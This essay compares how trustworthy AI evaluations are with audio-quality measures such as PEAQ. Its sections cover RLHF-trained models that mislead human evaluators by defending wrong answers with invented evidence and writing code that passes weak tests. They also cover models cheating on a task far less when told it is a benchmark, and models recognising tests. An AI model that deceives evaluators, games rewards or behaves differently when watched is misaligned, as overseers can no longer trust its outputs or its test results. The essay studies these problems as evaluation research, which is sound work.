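Users in OpenAI's trial seemed to like the sycophantic version of GPT-4o, but it was still a bad update. A codec can't fail in quite this way, because audio quality is defined by what listeners perceive. If trained listeners hear no difference between a codec's output and the original, its quality is as good as it can be. An AI model's answer to a factual question, however, is right or wrong whatever readers think of it.

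### Approval and correctness

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured how much approval and correctness can differ. They used reinforcement learning to train language models with 7 billion parameters on two tasks. In one, the model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program. The researchers had an answer key for the questions and an average of 34 tests for each programming problem, so they could check the human evaluators' judgments as well as the models' work.

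For the questions, the researchers tried two reward models, one trained on people's judgments of similar arguments and the other on votes from Chatbot Arena. They had too few human judgments of programs to train a third. Evaluators in a pilot study had typically checked each program with two or three simple tests of their own, so the researchers imitated this by rewarding any program that passed the two simplest tests for its problem.

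Evaluators then judged outputs from before and after training without knowing which was which. Thirty-five people hired online had three minutes for each answer, and ten students with programming experience had ten minutes for each program.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong outputs accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgments of arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
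| Questions, Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three experiments. After the models were trained on judgments of their arguments, the evaluators did worse than chance. The trained models defended wrong answers more consistently and invented more convincing evidence for them. Their programs were harder to read, so the students relied on their own tests, which many faulty programs passed. The students spent slightly longer on these programs than on the earlier ones, so they had not become careless. When the researchers rewarded actual correctness instead, the models gave more correct answers, and their wrong answers misled people far less often.

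By the usual standards of audio research, the reward for programs, which was based on two simple tests, was a very good measure. It correlated with evaluators' verdicts at 0.59, almost as well as the evaluators correlated with each other (0.63). The full set of tests correlated with the verdicts at only 0.49. The two simple tests predicted the verdicts better because they missed many of the same faults that the evaluators missed. Anyone who validated the two measures as PEAQ was validated, by comparing them with human grades, would therefore have chosen the worse measure of correctness.

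The time limits explain part of the result. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens (very roughly 3,800 words), which most people need about a quarter of an hour to read. Evaluators with more time might have caught many of the errors. The models were also small and are now old, so the percentages are weak evidence about current ones. But Chatbot Arena's voters have no answer key either, and many probably spend less than three minutes on a vote. For tasks where mistakes are hard to see, a benchmark based on quick approval is less trustworthy than PEAQ. For the tone of a letter or the appeal of a story, readers' approval is much closer to the quality that matters.

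### Proof checkers and mathematical understanding

Some AI output can be checked more reliably than any codec. A person or a model can write a proof in a formal language such as Lean, with enough detail for a program called a proof checker to verify that every step follows from the rules. A human reader may accept a confident argument or overlook a gap, but the checker rejects a proof with a missing step.

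A proof checker also withstands optimisation better than PESQ or a reward model. Unless the checker has a bug, a model trained to pass it can do so only by writing valid proofs. The main remaining risk is that the formal statement differs from the intended theorem. If someone accidentally adds a condition that no number can meet, the statement becomes trivially true, and proving it does not prove the intended theorem. A mathematician must therefore read the statement, but it is usually much shorter than the proof. Formalising a long proof used to take people years, but Anthropic reports that its Claude 5.2 models formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours.

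Proof checking is far more trustworthy as a test of whether a theorem is true than PEAQ is as a measure of sound quality. But people may want more from mathematics than true theorems. *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao, 2026), published on 11 September, contains a declaration by 25 Fields Medal winners, including Tao. They accept that AI can now solve major problems, but call solving problems "only a tool and proxy" for conceptual understanding.

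Their argument resembles the explanation of Goodhart's law in the earlier example of clarity and hidden faults. For generations, a solution to a famous problem was a reliable sign of new insight, because people could rarely find one without it. Other mathematicians then spent years simplifying the ideas and teaching them. This link between solutions and understanding came from the way human mathematicians work, and it may not hold for a system that produces proofs faster than people can absorb them. The declaration gives reasons to expect the link to fail but does not measure whether understanding has been lost.

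The best reply is Gowers's *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter* (2026). Gowers, also a Fields medallist, agrees that people learn a great deal from attempting problems, but objects to treating understanding as everyone's main goal. Some mathematicians solve problems in order to understand, while others value understanding because it helps them solve problems. Gowers has had early access to OpenAI's models but says the company has never paid him.

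Two other replies appear in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026). Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind argues that mathematicians already build on theorems they have not fully digested, so verified machine proofs add to their tools. M. Levent Doğan, a researcher in Munich, agrees with the medallists about understanding but points out that universities have long rewarded people for how many papers they publish, so the profession was already optimising a proxy before AI became good at it.

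Listeners in a BS.1116 test are told what to grade. Mathematicians have no agreed criteria for judging mathematics, and Gowers thinks the variety in what they value has been good for the subject. A checked proof is therefore excellent evidence that a model has proved a theorem, but much weaker evidence that it has advanced mathematics in the sense the medallists care about.

### Tasks without an original

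PEAQ needs the original recording to compute a grade, but there is no perfect answer to compare with a chatbot's career advice. References make a real difference to automatic scores, as the results for SCOREQ on music and for an LLM judge of translations showed.

Experimenters also use the original recording to screen listeners, hiding a copy among the test clips to identify anyone who can't hear the differences. Wen and colleagues could count their evaluators' mistakes only because they had chosen tasks with known answers. On an open-ended question, they couldn't have distinguished the same mistaken approvals from ordinary preferences.

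Finally, the original recording sets the top of the scale for a codec, so engineers can stop improving its sound once nobody can tell its output from the original. A professional's report sets no such limit for an AI model, because a better report is possible.

Comparing output with an original can mislead, because even an accurate measure of difference may penalise natural-sounding output, as the perception-distortion trade-off implies. Some AI tasks also don't need a reference answer. Evaluators can run a program, compare a translation with its source text, or check a summary against the article. Unlike BLEU and the signal-to-noise ratio, these checks allow many different good answers.

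The missing reference therefore matters most for advice, essays and similar work, where a judge has little to check an answer against. Automatic scores for such work deserve less trust than PEAQ's grades for the kinds of codec it was trained on. Experimenters could regain some of the protection a listening test provides by hiding answers with known errors among the others and excluding judges who miss them. This would show whether judges notice those errors, but not whether their other judgments are right.

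### One grade and many abilities

Listeners combine every difference they hear into one grade. AI models have many uses, and a single score across those uses makes sense only if the abilities they require tend to rise and fall together. Psychologists proposed that a common influence, called a general factor, affects people's scores on many mental tests, because people who do well on one test tend to do well on others.

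AI benchmarks show a similar pattern. In *One Capability or Many?*, Zhu (2026) analysed a leaderboard run by the company Artificial Analysis. The main sample contains 96 configurations, each a model with a particular reasoning setting, and 12 benchmarks, four of them meant to represent paid work or tool use. Every pair of benchmarks correlated positively, with an average correlation of 0.79. When Zhu extracted three factors, the first accounted for 74.5% of the benchmarks' shared variance. A standard comparison with random data supported keeping only the first.

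Other analyses found similar results. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found that one factor explained 75% of the variance across 156 models and ten benchmarks. It also used data from Artificial Analysis, so it is not a fully independent confirmation. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026), one component explained 90% of the variance across 19 models and five benchmarks.

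Some of this agreement arises because newer models are better at almost everything. In Zhu's data, release date accounts for about half of the variation in the first factor. Suppose two benchmarks correlate at 0.79 with each other and at 0.70 with release date. With date held constant, their correlation is

(0.79 − 0.70²) / (1 − 0.70²) = 0.30 / 0.51 = 0.59

One benchmark then explains about 35% of the variation in the other, instead of 62%. Buyers usually choose among recent models, so the lower figure is more relevant to them. Zhu's own adjustment for date reduced the first factor's share from 74.5% to 59.6%. The size of this drop is very uncertain, with a 95% interval from a 5-point rise to a 33-point fall. Adjusting for model size can have a similar effect. Zhu notes that *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* made this adjustment on another leaderboard, which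 lowered the average correlation between benchmarks from 0.64 to 0.48.

Some evidence also points to separate abilities. Zhu predicted each of the four economic benchmarks from the other 11. A simple average of those scores explained 77% of the variation, and a linear model with three factors explained 81%. The gain is small but unlikely to be due to chance. It disappeared with methods based on decision trees, though these predicted less accurately overall. Ho and colleagues, in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, cite an analysis by Burnham that found a second component called "Claudiness", a combination of strong coding with weaker vision and mathematics that was common in Claude models.

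*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* reports a correlation of only 0.04 between HumanEval, a programming benchmark, and MMLU-Pro, a test of difficult general knowledge. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the figure may depend on very few models. The paper treats five models with scores on both benchmarks as enough for a robust correlation.

Audio quality also has more than one dimension. PEAQ's features need different weights for speech and music, and it has no model of stereo hearing. But PEAQ has a single target, the average of listeners' grades. Programmers and translators need different things from an AI model, so even a perfectly accurate overall score could rank two models wrongly for one of them. Because of the general factor, an overall score is a good guide to whether a model is better than one from two years earlier. For choosing between recent models for a particular job,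 it is less trustworthy than a measure with a single clear target.

### Benchmark questions in the training data

A language model can memorise a benchmark's questions and answers, which a codec cannot do. A conventional codec applies the same procedure to every recording, whether or not it belongs to a well-known test. A neural codec might do better on music from its training data.

Removing the benchmark files from the training data is not enough to prevent this. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) notes that the questions also appear in blog posts, teaching materials and fine-tuning datasets, sometimes reworded or translated. Some developers deliberately include the questions to raise their models' scores. A new benchmark offers only temporary protection because people soon copy it to other websites and datasets, as *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant*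 (2026) points out.

The developers of the K2-Horizon models searched all their training data for questions from 208 benchmarks. Their program looked for any sequence of eight tokens that a document shared with a benchmark item, then checked how far the match continued. *K2-Horizon* (2026) reports that contamination was highest in the data used to fine-tune the models' reasoning, at 0.026% of documents. The developers removed the matching documents for the 18 benchmarks on which they report results.

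The 0.026% rate is a share of the training data, so it doesn't measure how much of the benchmarks that data contained. In a dataset of ten million documents, it would amount to 2,600 documents, which could contain every question in several benchmarks. The search also could not find paraphrases or translations. It shows that direct copies were a tiny part of one developer's data, but not how much the remaining material raises the models' scores.

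Contamination may distort rankings less than the scores themselves. Zhu cites an earlier AI price index based on benchmark scores. Leaving out the benchmarks flagged for contamination changed the index considerably but hardly changed the order of the models (rank correlation 0.998). This is plausible if most developers train on similar web pages and their scores rise by similar amounts. Small differences between models may still be unreliable, since OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified suggested that memorization could account for much of six months' progress.

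A contaminated benchmark can still be useful for ranking models of very different strength. But its scores are a less reliable estimate of what a model can do on new problems than PEAQ's grade is of how listeners would rate an unfamiliar recording encoded with a familiar type of codec.

### Models that recognise a test

A language model may also recognise that it is being tested, an ability researchers call evaluation awareness. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured this in *EvalDetectBench* with 413 records of evaluations and 333 records of ordinary use. They showed each record to a model and asked up to five questions, such as whether the user seemed to have a real need. The model's score for a record was the share of its answers that pointed to an evaluation.

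The researchers reported AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen evaluation gets a higher score than a randomly chosen record of ordinary use, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The 12 models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model from each of the three companies with closed models scored higher than its predecessors. In 2025, Needham and colleagues found values up to 0.83 for nine models, but on different records and questions, so the two sets of results do not show a trend.

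Li and colleagues treat their results as an upper limit, because a model that can recognise a test when asked might not consider the question unprompted. The limit holds only if the models answered honestly. The records of ordinary use came from public collections and may not resemble a company's real traffic. Some of the difference also reflected writing style, since every model rated conversations generated by Claude Opus 4.5 as the most like ordinary use.

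Models also carry some information internally about whether a prompt is a test. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) trained simple classifiers on the internal activity of six open models. In every model, the classifiers distinguished test prompts from ordinary ones with an AUROC above 0.7. But a model can represent this information without using it, so measuring its effect on behaviour requires separate experiments.

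peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, ran one such experiment. The blogger gave two Claude models a task that offered an opportunity to cheat. In half of the conditions, the prompt began with a sentence identifying the task as part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour.

| Model | Cheating rate without the sentence | Cheating rate with it |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% |
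| Claude Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% |

An evaluator who ran only the labelled version would have estimated Fable 5.2's cheating rate at about a fifth of its rate without the label. The experiment used a single task and took a few days, and peralice calls the findings very tentative. The added sentence may also have reminded the model to behave well, which would make it a poor test of what happens when a model notices by itself.

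Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos 5.2, discussed in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), suggests that models are often aware of being tested. An investigator with access to the model's internal activity reviewed transcripts of automated tests, and a judge scored each one. In 43% of them, the judge concluded that the model had treated the situation as a test and that this had influenced a substantive choice. The figures for three earlier models were 32% to 36%. cheema objects that Anthropic gives almost no estimate of how the choices changed, so readers can't tell whether the tests made the model look better or worse than it is.

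Evaluation awareness is most serious for tests of honesty and safety, which are meant to predict how a model behaves when nobody is testing it. It probably matters less for tests of ability. If a model tries harder because it recognises a mathematics test, its score still shows what it can do when it tries. The score would be misleading, though, if the model underperformed on purpose or exploited a flaw in the scoring.

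In audio, the listeners can react to the test, as the students who had learned the word "anchor" did. Experimenters can hide such labels from people, but it is harder to hide every clue that a task is artificial from an AI model. In this respect, safety benchmarks are clearly less trustworthy than PEAQ.

### Changing tasks and independent checks

PEAQ's features still predict listeners' scores well when researchers fit new weights, partly because human hearing has hardly changed since PEAQ's developers built their ear model. The tasks people give AI models, however, change within months, and benchmarks also become outdated quickly. Zhu cites a study by Akhtar and colleagues (2026), which found that nearly half of 60 benchmarks were saturated, meaning they could no longer distinguish between the best models, and that older benchmarks were more likely to be saturated.

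PEAQ's standard still contains weights from the 1990s, and its stability did not keep it accurate on new codecs. AI researchers replace benchmarks more readily, so a good new benchmark can be a better guide to current models than PEAQ is to neural codecs. However, evidence that the benchmark agrees with human judgment will go out of date sooner than similar evidence for PEAQ.

Audio also had an institution that tested the measure itself, with a neutral site and hidden recordings. Independent evaluations of AI models often depend more on the companies they assess. In November, METR (2026) published a summary of its pre-release tests of Claude Mythos 5.2. METR received no payment, but it relied on access to the model and on information from Anthropic, including questionnaire answers and an interview with a researcher. METR wrote the first draft, Anthropic could review and edit it, and METR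 approved the final text. METR disclosed this arrangement at the top of the page, but the arrangement gave Anthropic more influence over the published result than PEAQ's developers had over the grades from Swisscom.

Some AI evaluation is more independent. Artificial Analysis runs every model itself under the same conditions, and Zhu's copy of its leaderboard contained 548 configurations. This makes scores comparable across companies, but it does not show that the benchmarks predict anything people care about. WMT comes closer to the ITU's process because it compares metrics with human ratings every year. For most other uses of AI, nobody regularly makes such a comparison, so the benchmarks for those uses have weaker support than PEAQ had in 1998. Unlike the gap between approval and correctness, this weakness comes from how people organise the work, and other fields could copy WMT's campaigns.
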